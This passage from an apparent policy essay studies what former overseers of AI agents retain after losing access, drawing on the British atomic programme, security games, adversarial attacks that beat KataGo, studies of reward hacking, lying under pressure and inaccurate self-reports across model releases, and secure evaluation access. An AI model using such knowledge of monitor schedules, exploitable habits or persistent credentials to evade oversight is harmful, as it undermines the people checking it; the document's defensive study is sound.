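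The same rule might have ended American testing. In early 2025 the new administration was hostile to much of its predecessor's AI policy, and the institute had few defenders in it. By May 2026 officials were interested in testing again. They could build on existing relationships and more than a year of further work, but with automatic expiry they might have had to start over.

Useful arrangements can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave US companies legal protection when they shared information about cyber threats with the government and with each other. It had supporters in both parties, but it expired on 30 September 2025 as Congress failed to agree on a budget. Congress took about six weeks to restore it. A gap that long would be longer than the 30 days of early access to a model under the June order.

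Another safeguard is shared consent, which requires several bodies to approve before anyone gets access or uses it for a new purpose. If *k* of *n* bodies must agree, someone who wants to misuse the access has to control *k* of them, while someone who wants to block it needs *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five bodies and three required approvals, both numbers are three. Requiring all five to agree makes misuse very difficult, but it also means that a developer that dislikes scrutiny could stop a legitimate test with the help of a single body.

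These numbers are meaningful only if the bodies are independent of each other. The June order requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency before deciding which models it covers. A new president can replace all four, so consultation may improve the decision but offers no protection against a change of president. A court, a committee of Congress with members from both parties, or an allied government would add more protection, because an election does not normally change control of all of them at once.

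Telenor had a version of shared consent. It sent the most dangerous requests to a second team in Norway, beyond the army's reach. According to the lawsuit, that team recommended compliance in several cases. But the records were already in Myanmar, and people there could open them without the team's approval. A second approval is much stronger if nobody can read the information without it, for example because a body abroad holds part of the decryption key. Even then, the army could have threatened local employees to put pressure on that body.

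Both safeguards harm oversight least if they apply only to the most dangerous access. An institute could have permanent permission to query models before release, while its access to versions without safeguards expired every year. It could also need an independent body's consent to use results for anything other than safety testing. If a renewal came late, the institute would lose access to the versions without safeguards but could finish its report from the results it already had. An incoming government would still inherit a working institute, but would need that body's consent to use it for another purpose.

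## A partner shut out: British atomic scientists after 1946

Britain's exclusion from American nuclear weapons research shows what a former partner can achieve after years without access, which the AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show. Nineteen British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the collaboration, and in October 1952 Britain tested its own bomb.

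Although these scientists had been helping to build something rather than overseeing it, they were in the same position as a former overseer when their access ended. They had almost no files but knew a great deal.

### The Quebec Agreement

Britain and the United States shared nuclear research from 1940. When the US Army took over the American project in 1942, it restricted the exchange so severely that little useful information passed between the two countries. John Anderson, the British minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that July that Britain's early lead was "a dwindling asset", because the Americans would soon have nothing to learn from it.

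Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret on 19 August 1943. They agreed to pool their countries' work. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. The United States could also limit Britain's commercial use of nuclear energy after the war.

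In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their countries' atomic collaboration in peacetime. Roosevelt died seven months later, and the promise did not bind his successor, Harry Truman. American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which someone had misfiled among a naval aide's papers.

### What the British worked on at Los Alamos

The laboratory placed the British in its existing groups. Six of them headed joint groups, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983). Otto Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core evenly. William Penney, a mathematician who later led the British bomb project, worked on explosives.

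Britain would later need both plutonium and polonium. None of the British had joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and none had worked on polonium, which the bomb needed to start its chain reaction.

### How the exchange ended

In November 1945 Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, promised "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The Americans soon limited the cooperation to basic science, and in April 1946 Truman told Attlee that he felt no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant.

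Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, on 1 August 1946. It created a category of "restricted data" that American officials could not share even with allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Penney was in the Pacific at the time, helping with bomb tests at the Americans' request.

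Congress had some reason to worry about leaks. While it debated the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal who had spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, though nobody in Washington knew this yet. The act came too late to prevent that leak, and it also applied to the mission's loyal members.

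### Rebuilding the bomb from memory

A British cabinet committee decided on 8 January 1947 to build a bomb. Penney's team planned to copy the American design so that it could keep what one of its documents called "the safe feeling [of] making an object known to be successful".

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that the former members of the British mission compiled a working manual from memory, because they had agreed to leave their written records at Los Alamos. Fuchs contributed most, since he had memorised a great deal to pass to the Soviet Union and, unlike his colleagues, had also taken written material. The British team therefore benefited from his copies more than any other team except the Soviet one.

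The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but were much less sure how to make them. They had picked up some tricks for handling plutonium, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. They had to work out how to produce and handle polonium. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos.

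Even the plan to make a copy failed. The British considered it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon, so Penney reluctantly changed the design in September 1950. The team changed it again in 1951.

Penney had first estimated that he would need about 220 staff. By early 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon, not counting industrial workers. Britain exploded it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build it.

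### How much time Britain lost

The original American project had taken about three years. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the first five countries to build a bomb:

| Country | Start of project | First test | What designers had from an earlier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description and diagram from Fuchs; no experienced people |
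| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Experienced people; few documents |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No designers with experience; no known attempt to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No designers with experience; some Soviet data |

Britain took about as long to develop a bomb as France, which had nobody who had designed one before. What British scientists remembered from Los Alamos may therefore have saved less time than the British hoped. But the comparison is rough, because French designers started eight years later, when more information was public, and the two countries had different financial and industrial resources.

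The revocation caused only part of the difference between three years and almost six. Britain was poor after the war, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Britain also had to produce its own plutonium, and Penney's first shipment of it arrived only in June 1952, so even a perfect set of American drawings would not have allowed a much earlier test. The loss of American help caused some of the plutonium delay too, because the British had to design their own reactors, and faulty calculations reduced the output.

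In negotiations in 1949, Britain offered to stop making bombs if the two countries resumed a full exchange and the United States stored American bombs in Britain under British control. Opposition in Washington and Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks. If they had succeeded, Britain might have had usable weapons two years or more before it tested its own bomb.

Part of this delay had little military effect, because the Royal Air Force received its first British bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft that could carry them until 1955. Britain's technical disadvantage lasted longer. The bomb it tested in 1952 used technology that the Americans had demonstrated seven years earlier. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb a month later, and Britain needed another five years to do the same.

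### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi explain why a bomb is hard to copy by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. Under their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can pass it on without meeting, for example in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how.

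MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb designers depend on this second kind, tacit knowledge, which passes from experienced people to beginners who work alongside them. Without beginners, it can die out. If all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of that knowledge. In this limited sense, they argue, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

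They offer three kinds of evidence:

- The physicists of the 1940s underestimated the engineering. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.
- They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. The designers said that even the best computer models could not replace judgement gained from years of design and testing.
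- Countries that received a design still struggled to use it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's description.

A group of prominent American defence scholars, whom MacKenzie quotes, takes the opposite view, comparing the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. The historical record partly supports them. Every country that built a bomb after the United States appears to have succeeded in its first test, which would be surprising if the essential skills could only pass from person to person. Designers can also now buy computers and precision machines that early designers lacked.

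MacKenzie concedes that the first tests count against a strong version of the argument. He also acknowledges that the designers he interviewed had a reason to stress personal judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. He answers the point about bought equipment with the example of Iraq, which acquired a great deal of it and still had no working bomb in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. But Iraq had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid and had trouble producing enriched uranium, so its failure is weak evidence about design skills alone.

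In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, Dennis lists what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, scientists, computing power, money, capable institutions and a test site. He then asks how essential tacit knowledge is. A country could have the skills and still lack something else on that list.

The more modest claim, that missing skills cause delay, fits the British case well. The idea that skills fade is also still used. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

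A country that revokes access therefore stops its former partner from practising as well as from receiving new information. Penney's team kept its skills by starting its own project within months. If Britain had waited twenty years, it would probably have lost most of what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

### The return of cooperation

The partners first resumed a limited exchange of information because the Americans wanted Britain's share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. The two countries had been dividing the ore equally, and Britain was building up a stockpile while American planners feared a shortage. In January 1948 the partners replaced the Quebec Agreement with the *modus vivendi*. Under it, the United States received all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and Britain and Canada received some technical information.

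Even this limited exchange helped Britain. In 1948 Walter Zinn, an American reactor expert, visited and warned British engineers about how graphite behaves under radiation. The engineers changed the layout of their reactors' graphite blocks, which workers were already cutting. Without him, Britain might have discovered the problem later and at greater cost.

Weapons cooperation resumed in 1958. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the previous November, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite, Sputnik. Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed a defence agreement in July that allowed them to exchange nuclear information, materials and technology.

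According to Fakley, when the scientists compared their work, they found that the two countries had developed remarkably similar weapons during the years apart. Fakley was a British defence official and Penney edited his article, so neither was a neutral judge of British achievements. But the American government's decision to share its secrets again is evidence that it considered the British programme worth working with.

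### What revoking access cost each side

The McMahon Act made Britain's bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it did not stop Britain from building one or permanently keep the main principles of American weapons from British scientists. It also did little to stop the Soviet Union, the adversary Congress worried about most, because the Soviets already had Fuchs's description of the bomb, and they tested their own three years before Britain did.

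The act strained the alliance too. Attlee later wrote that Britain needed its own bomb because the United States might withdraw into isolation. In 1949 the Americans offered to let Britain use some of their bombs if it gave up its own programme. British officials refused because they did not want Britain, as a great power, to depend on another country for such a weapon. They had already lost access once, so they had good reason to doubt that the offer would last.

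The revocation was probably not the only reason Britain built a bomb. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, wrote that the idea of an independent deterrent was already "well entrenched" during the war. But the revocation made a separate programme more urgent and the American offer less attractive. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) describes the British programme as both an offshoot of the American project and an independent one.

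### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI models change much faster than bombs did. A seven-year-old bomb design was still devastating in 1952, so what the British remembered stayed useful throughout their project. Someone who knows how an AI agent behaves may find within months that its developer has replaced it. This makes revocation more effective against a former overseer who might misuse that knowledge, although experiments are a better guide than history to how quickly the knowledge becomes outdated. It also makes revocation more harmful to oversight. Britain could catch up after years without American help, but the UK's AI institute missed an entire release during a dispute with Washington in 2026 that lasted only weeks.

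Knowing how to build a bomb was also of little use without uranium or plutonium, which were scarce. A former overseer needs no scarce material to predict an agent's behaviour, and so faces fewer obstacles after losing access than the British scientists did. Building a rival to the most advanced models is more like building a bomb, because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Revoking access can therefore cause a much longer delay for a competitor that wants to train its own model than for someone who only wants to exploit an existing one.

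The Soviet team had a detailed description of the bomb and still needed four years, because it had to acquire the skills and build the factories. Model weights, by contrast, already contain the results of training, so anyone with suitable computers and ordinary engineering skills can run a copied model without knowing how its developer made it. Tacit knowledge would still help the developer stay ahead with its next model, but it would not protect the copied one. If a former partner has the weights, revocation is therefore much weaker than it was in 1946, and the developer has more reason never to hand them over.

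Once Penney's team had some plutonium, it could also repeat the American experiments and recover what the British had lost, because plutonium behaves the same in England as in New Mexico. An evaluator who loses access to an AI model has no such option, because studying a different model, or training one, would not reveal how the original behaves.

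## What a former overseer can still predict: leaked strategies and the Go experiments

How long a former overseer can still predict an AI agent depends on what they know about it. Knowing the agent's next random choice stops being useful as soon as the developer changes how the agent makes that choice, but knowing its habits can remain useful through several new versions.

### A guard with a habit

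In this illustrative example, an AI agent guards one of two sites each night, and an intruder breaks into one. He succeeds if he picks the unguarded site.

If the agent chooses evenly at random, the intruder succeeds half the time. But computers usually generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can work out the choices in advance. An intruder who knows the seed always succeeds. When the developer changes the seed, his success rate returns to half.

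Suppose instead that the agent guards site A on 70% of nights. An intruder who knows this goes to site B every night and succeeds 70% of the time. A new seed changes which nights the agent spends at A but not how many, so it does not lower the intruder's success rate.

The developer has to change the habit itself, for example by retraining the agent. Suppose each retraining leaves the habit in place with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes the agent choose evenly from then on. If the intruder keeps going to site B, his expected success after one retraining is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. After *n* retrainings it is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ. This is about 0.60 after three retrainings, when he still has about half of his original advantage over guessing, and about 0.52 after ten.

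Retraining could also reverse the habit, so that the agent guards site B on 70% of nights. An intruder who relied on his old knowledge would then succeed only 30% of the time, less often than someone who guessed. He could correct the mistake if he could watch the agent for a few weeks. Old knowledge is therefore more dangerous when its holder also has some current access.

### What a leak costs a defender who plans for it

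Security researchers have studied a more general version of this problem. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender first decides how often to guard each site, and an attacker studies those odds before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this kind of game to schedule its checkpoints.

The model assumes that the attacker already knows the odds, so the defender chooses the odds that work best when they are public. A former staff member who remembers the odds therefore gains no advantage that the plan didn't already account for. In the example above, the agent's 70% habit is dangerous because nobody chose it with an informed intruder in mind. If the two sites are equally valuable, choosing each with 50% probability is safe to disclose.

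In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) ask what happens if the attacker also learns part of the defender's actual choice for the day, for example through surveillance or an insider. In their example, a defender has two guards for four sites. If the attacker strikes site 1 or 2, the defender scores 1 point if the site is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. At site 3 or 4, the defender scores 2 if the site is guarded and loses 1 if it isn't. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

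Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding sites 1 and 2 each two-thirds of the time and sites 3 and 4 each one-third of the time. The average score is then zero whichever site the attacker strikes. A leak could let the attacker see whether site 1 has a guard today.

| How the defender places the two guards | Average score with the leak |
|---|---|
| At sites 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise at 3 and 4 together | −4/3 |
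| Same odds for each site, but spread over all six possible pairs | −8/9 |
| One always at site 1; the other at site 2 with probability 5/9, or at 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each | −1/3 |

Under the plan in the top row, an attacker who looks at site 1 learns where both guards are. The best possible plan, in the bottom row, always puts a guard at site 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there. Planning for the leak recovers three-quarters of what the defender would otherwise lose. The defender still loses the remaining quarter because one guard has to stay at site 1.

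Xu and colleagues also tested larger games. Planning for a leak from one site reduced the loss by about half in simulated games with 20 sites and 10 guards, and by about a third on data from the Los Angeles airport. Calculating the best plan becomes very hard as the number of sites grows, unless only a few of them can leak. When any site could leak, a simpler method that made the combinations of guarded sites as random as possible did almost as well.

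These leaks reveal a choice the defender has already made, so they are more like the stolen seed than the habit. But the attacker gains most when he also knows which sites the defender tends to guard together. For example, a former overseer might remember that a developer's monitoring staff neglect one kind of agent whenever they are busy with another. A single glimpse of what the staff were doing today would then help the former overseer much more than it would help a stranger.

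The defender in these games knows the odds exactly and can change them at will. Developers lack this control over most of an AI agent's tendencies, which emerge from training and which they may never have measured.

### A weakness in the best Go programs

Experiments on the board game Go between 2022 and 2024 showed how much someone can gain from studying an agent's habits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself.

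The researchers had grey-box access, which let them run KataGo's neural network on any position. They trained an opposing program against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with earlier, weaker versions that KataGo's developer had published.

The researchers' first program learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passing, the program lost all 1,000 games it played against the protected version.

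Next they trained a second program against the protected version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This program led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, usually while KataGo still rated its own win as almost certain. The program won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches. At that setting KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Against an unprotected KataGo making ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer, the program won 72% of 50 games.

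The program was bad at Go in general. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it easily. Its success came entirely from being able to predict what KataGo would do.

A person could use this knowledge too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the program's games and then played the same way without a computer's help. The project's web page *Human games* reports that he beat the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS in 14 of 15 games. He won another game after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a top human player beat almost any opponent.

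Pelrine needed only to remember the pattern and have an opponent who would play him. If he had been a former overseer, closing his account and recovering his files would not have stopped him from playing a public bot.

Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. Pelrine did better, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. A person can adapt to an unfamiliar opponent, but the attacking program kept choosing moves as if it were playing KataGo. Other players have since used the pattern against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one in the same way.

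But an attack that worked against a version of KataGo from early in its training did not transfer well even to later versions.

### What each defence achieved

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked and tried two further defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. They also trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's.

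| Defence | Wins for the old attack | Wins for an attack trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2023 | 0 of 50 games with search | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More of the same training, version of December 2023 | None | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% at 65,536 visits |
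| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

A former overseer who had kept only a copy of an old attack would have won almost no games, as the middle column shows. To get the results in the right column, the researchers had to query the defended program many times while training their new attack. Revoking access is therefore useful even if the person keeps what they know. It has much less effect once a model is sold to the public, although an ordinary customer usually cannot see as much of a model's output as the Go researchers could.

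The new attacks often took little computing power. One used less than 5% of the computing power spent training the program from the nine-round experiment, and won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. But the defences did make attacks harder. The same attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Someone who remembered the general weakness would have known where to look even after each defence made their old method useless. But this advantage over a stranger may have been small. The attack that won 81% of its games started from an early version of the attacking program that had not yet learned the ring pattern, and it found the pattern anyway. Revoking access cannot protect a system for long if outsiders can easily rediscover its weakness.

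Knowledge of the network's internals seems to have gone out of date faster than knowledge of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced KataGo's misjudgement of rings to unusual activity in a few parts of its 26th layer. The added training changed that activity, so a detailed map of the old network would no longer have been accurate, but new versions of the ring attack still worked.

The vision transformer helps explain why the weakness persisted. It was a new network trained only on its own games, yet it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks were not the cause, and suspect self-play training, which the programs shared. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

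### What carries over from one language model to the next

Language models change in more ways than KataGo did, because developers alter their data, size and training methods as well as their weights. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 give indirect evidence about which behaviors persist through these changes.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave identical prompts to models released over four years. In one test, a user pressured a model over four turns, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

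How models resisted or gave in depended more on the company that built them. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Meta's questioned the user's plan more often, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. Someone who knew only an older Anthropic model could probably have predicted the style of a newer one's refusal, but would have overestimated how often it gave in.

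One tendency even reversed between early and recent releases. Parikh asked models to choose between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, and compared a neutral question with a sentence ending in "right?". In Claude models, adding "right?" raised agreement by 7 percentage points in early releases but lowered it by 32 in recent ones. In OpenAI's GPT models, the effect went from a 4-point rise to a 28-point fall. An outdated forecast would have gotten the direction of the effect wrong, just as the intruder's forecast was wrong after the guard switched sites.

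Two models released during the study continued the trend, so someone who had followed several generations could have made a better forecast than someone who remembered only the last version. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead raised agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average, so some tendencies are common to nearly every model, whatever its age.

A former overseer who remembers a model accurately may still be unable to predict how an agent built on it will behave. When a user insisted on something that a project's own documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's programming tool and in all six in another tool. A developer could therefore make some of the overseer's forecasts wrong by changing the software around a model, without retraining it.

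Parikh, the study's only author, calls the findings preliminary. Each test used one wording, the conversational tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, and the agent tests ran each scenario only three times. The models' release dates also vary with their size and training, so the study cannot show which of the three altered the behaviour.

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared how 32 models from six families answered 10,000 prompts. For 21 of the models, the model with the most similar answers was from the same family. GPT-3.5 Turbo differed greatly from GPT-2, but the changes between releases since 2024 have been much smaller. Newer models from different companies have also become more alike.

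This suggests that a typical successor answers ordinary questions much as its predecessor did. But the prompts came from public benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and tests of common sense, so some of the similarity may arise only because newer models give the correct answer more often. The average change could also be small even if behavior changed a lot in the few situations an attacker cares about.

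Evidence from personality tests is older and mixed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores stayed stable across two versions over about four months. It also notes that stability varies considerably between models, tests and traits, and that instructions to play a character could shift the same model's scores.

### How well other models predict a new one

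A former overseer might predict how a new model will behave from other models they can still use. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested something similar in *Strangers to Themselves*, with nine base models from six companies, three of them in two settings. They averaged other models' behavior in a range of situations and checked whether this predicted where a given model would misbehave most, or score best. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

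| Behaviour | Correlation with other models' average |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 0.89 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when a user objects | 0.67 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.31 |
| Breaking rules in two sets of agent tasks | −0.09 and 0.38 |

Someone who had studied only public models could predict the behaviours near the top of this table almost as well as someone who knew the previous employer's secrets, so revoking a former overseer's access does little to keep those behaviours private. The behaviours near the bottom differ more between models, so knowledge of them is more exclusive, and a former overseer would find it harder to replace by studying other models.

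Blandfort and Pawar did not test how well a model predicts its own successor. The habits that distinguish one company's agent from another's might persist through several releases or disappear in the next one.

Another part of the experiment resembles the position of a former overseer working from old notes. The researchers gave an AI analyst the name of a model and a record of its behaviour in some situations, and asked it to forecast the model's behaviour in others. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the model's actual behaviour, compared with 0.53 for the average of other models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that average came from the same situations the analyst was forecasting, and a human expert might do better than the analyst. But the result suggests that even with good records of a model, forecasts about untested situations are only modestly accurate.

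A former overseer could not easily get the missing information by asking the new model how it would behave. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and tended to understate harmful behaviour.

### Whether findings about internals carry over

An overseer with white-box access may have learned how a model internally represents a concept, such as the idea that it is being tested. Whether this knowledge helps with the next model depends on how similar the two networks are. Qiao and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found substantial agreement between the internal features of different language models, especially for certain concepts. They also cite Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), who found that networks diverge more than the theory of a common representation implies.

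Both findings concern general similarity between networks and do not test whether a specific discovery about one version holds for the next. Even if a successor has the same feature, it may be in a different place, and finding it would require the new model's activations. A former overseer without white-box access could probably use the discovery only as a hint about how the new model might behave. It is worth more to an overseer who still has access and could use it as a starting point for the next investigation.

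### Fast replacement against shared training

Developers often replace their models within months. If the developer in the illustrative example retrained its agent every two months, the informed intruder's success rate would fall from 70% to about 55% in a year.

That result depends heavily on the assumed probability of 0.8. If each retraining preserved the habit with probability 0.95, the intruder would still succeed about 65% of the time after a year. None of the studies above measures this probability directly, but they indicate when it is likely to be high. The Go weakness survived a change of network when the training method stayed the same. A developer that reuses its training methods and data for each release should therefore expect some habits to return, even if it changes the weights often.

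Fast replacement works best against detailed knowledge, such as an exact failure rate or a prompt that gets past one version's safeguards. It works less well against general knowledge of how a company's models tend to fail, which is also the easiest kind to remember without files. But general knowledge is often less secret, because outsiders can find the same tendencies by testing public models.

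Many of an agent's habits also persist because developers want them to. Customers need an agent that follows instructions reliably, so making it unpredictable to confuse former overseers would make it less useful to everyone else. Predicting that an agent will refuse a dangerous request doesn't help an attacker, so the developer mainly has to worry about habits that an attacker could exploit.

### The cost of changing an agent on purpose

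When an overseer leaves, a developer could deliberately change the agent's habits that the overseer knows about, but the current overseers would then have to relearn the agent's behaviour. Their test results would describe the old version, and any monitoring tuned to its usual mistakes might miss new ones. Outside evaluators alone might need another 20 business days, the period Charnock and colleagues cite for most evaluations.

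In the nine-round Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Current overseers do similar work when they look for an agent's weaknesses. A developer might therefore avoid a risk with little effort by changing the agent, but leave its overseers with most of the work.

After the developer changes the agent, the former overseer no longer knows it well, but neither does anyone else until the current overseers have examined it. The current overseers should be able to catch up first because they can test the agent before release and without safeguards. They lose this advantage if the developer releases the agent before they have had time to examine it.

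A narrower change would preserve more of what the current overseers know. KataGo's developer started by using ring positions in only 0.08% of training games, which defeated the original attack but not its variations. Narrow training can also have wider effects than intended. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour more accurately, the training also changed that behaviour. So overseers would have to check at least some of the habits the developer had meant to leave alone.

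The developer avoids most of this burden where a safeguard can depend on a random choice instead of a habit. For instance, if the developer selects agent transcripts for review at random, it can replace the seed after an overseer leaves, much as it would change a key. The current overseers would have nothing to relearn, because the agent would behave exactly as before.

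## Testing without handing over copies: hosted access, enclaves and changed keys

In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and someone published the model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could stop sending out copies, but it could not recall those already in circulation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the leak as an example of what can go wrong when outsiders receive access. RUSI published the framework with funding from Google and contributions from 39 specialists.

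A developer can avoid such a loss by letting overseers test a model without giving them a copy. It can host the model itself, issue credentials that expire, have evaluators work on its own machines, run the test in protected hardware called a secure enclave, or combine these methods.

### Queries to a model the developer hosts

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends prompts and receives answers over the internet without getting a copy of the weights. The developer can end this access by disabling the evaluator's account.

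An evaluator can go beyond black-box tests on a hosted model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on a model indirectly, without copying its weights. For example, the evaluator could send the developer a program that compares the model's activations when it lies and when it tells the truth. The developer would still have to decide how much of the program's output to release, because detailed activations could help someone reconstruct the model.

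The evaluator keeps the model's answers after the account closes. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through queries as medium, because a competitor could use the answers for distillation.

Hosted access also exposes the evaluator's questions to the developer, so they could leak into its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI took this risk in their joint tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to record the questions, but an evaluator can't easily check that it has kept the promise. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this concern is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and never on the fully private questions.

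The evaluator also can't be sure which model is answering. A developer could supply a cautious version for the test and sell a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help evaluators compare results, but they would still have to trust the developer to attach the right identifier.

### Credentials that expire

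A password or access token can have an end date, after which the server rejects it. Access then ends even if nobody at the developer has noticed that the evaluator changed jobs or that a competitor bought the evaluation firm. An end date would also have prevented the lapse over inbox access that Jasmine Wang describes at OpenAI.

Hurel and colleagues call access that outlasts its authorised period "access persistence". They rate this risk as medium for an evaluator who can only send queries, but high for one who can change a model's internals or reach its servers and connected tools. Access to servers is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. They are expert judgements, and there are few public incidents to test them against.

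An expiry date ends only the credential it is attached to. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens belonging to a Salesloft chatbot. Some were refresh tokens, which software uses to get a new credential when the old one expires, so a thief can keep renewing access. An evaluator with access to a connected tool could also leave a hidden way back in. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend offboarding checklists and searches for dormant accounts as well as automatic expiry.

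Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a forgotten account but may interrupt a long test. A developer could issue credentials for one week at a time and renew them for as long as the agreement lasts. An evaluator whose status changed would then keep access for at most a week. But a developer unhappy with early findings could delay a renewal and blame an administrative problem. The agreement could prevent this by making renewal automatic unless the developer gives one of a few listed reasons.

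### Work on the developer's own machines

Evaluators can instead use computers that the developer owns, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The developer can block file transfers while they work and collect the computers when the evaluators leave. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but did not consider it feasible yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made it work for small teams.

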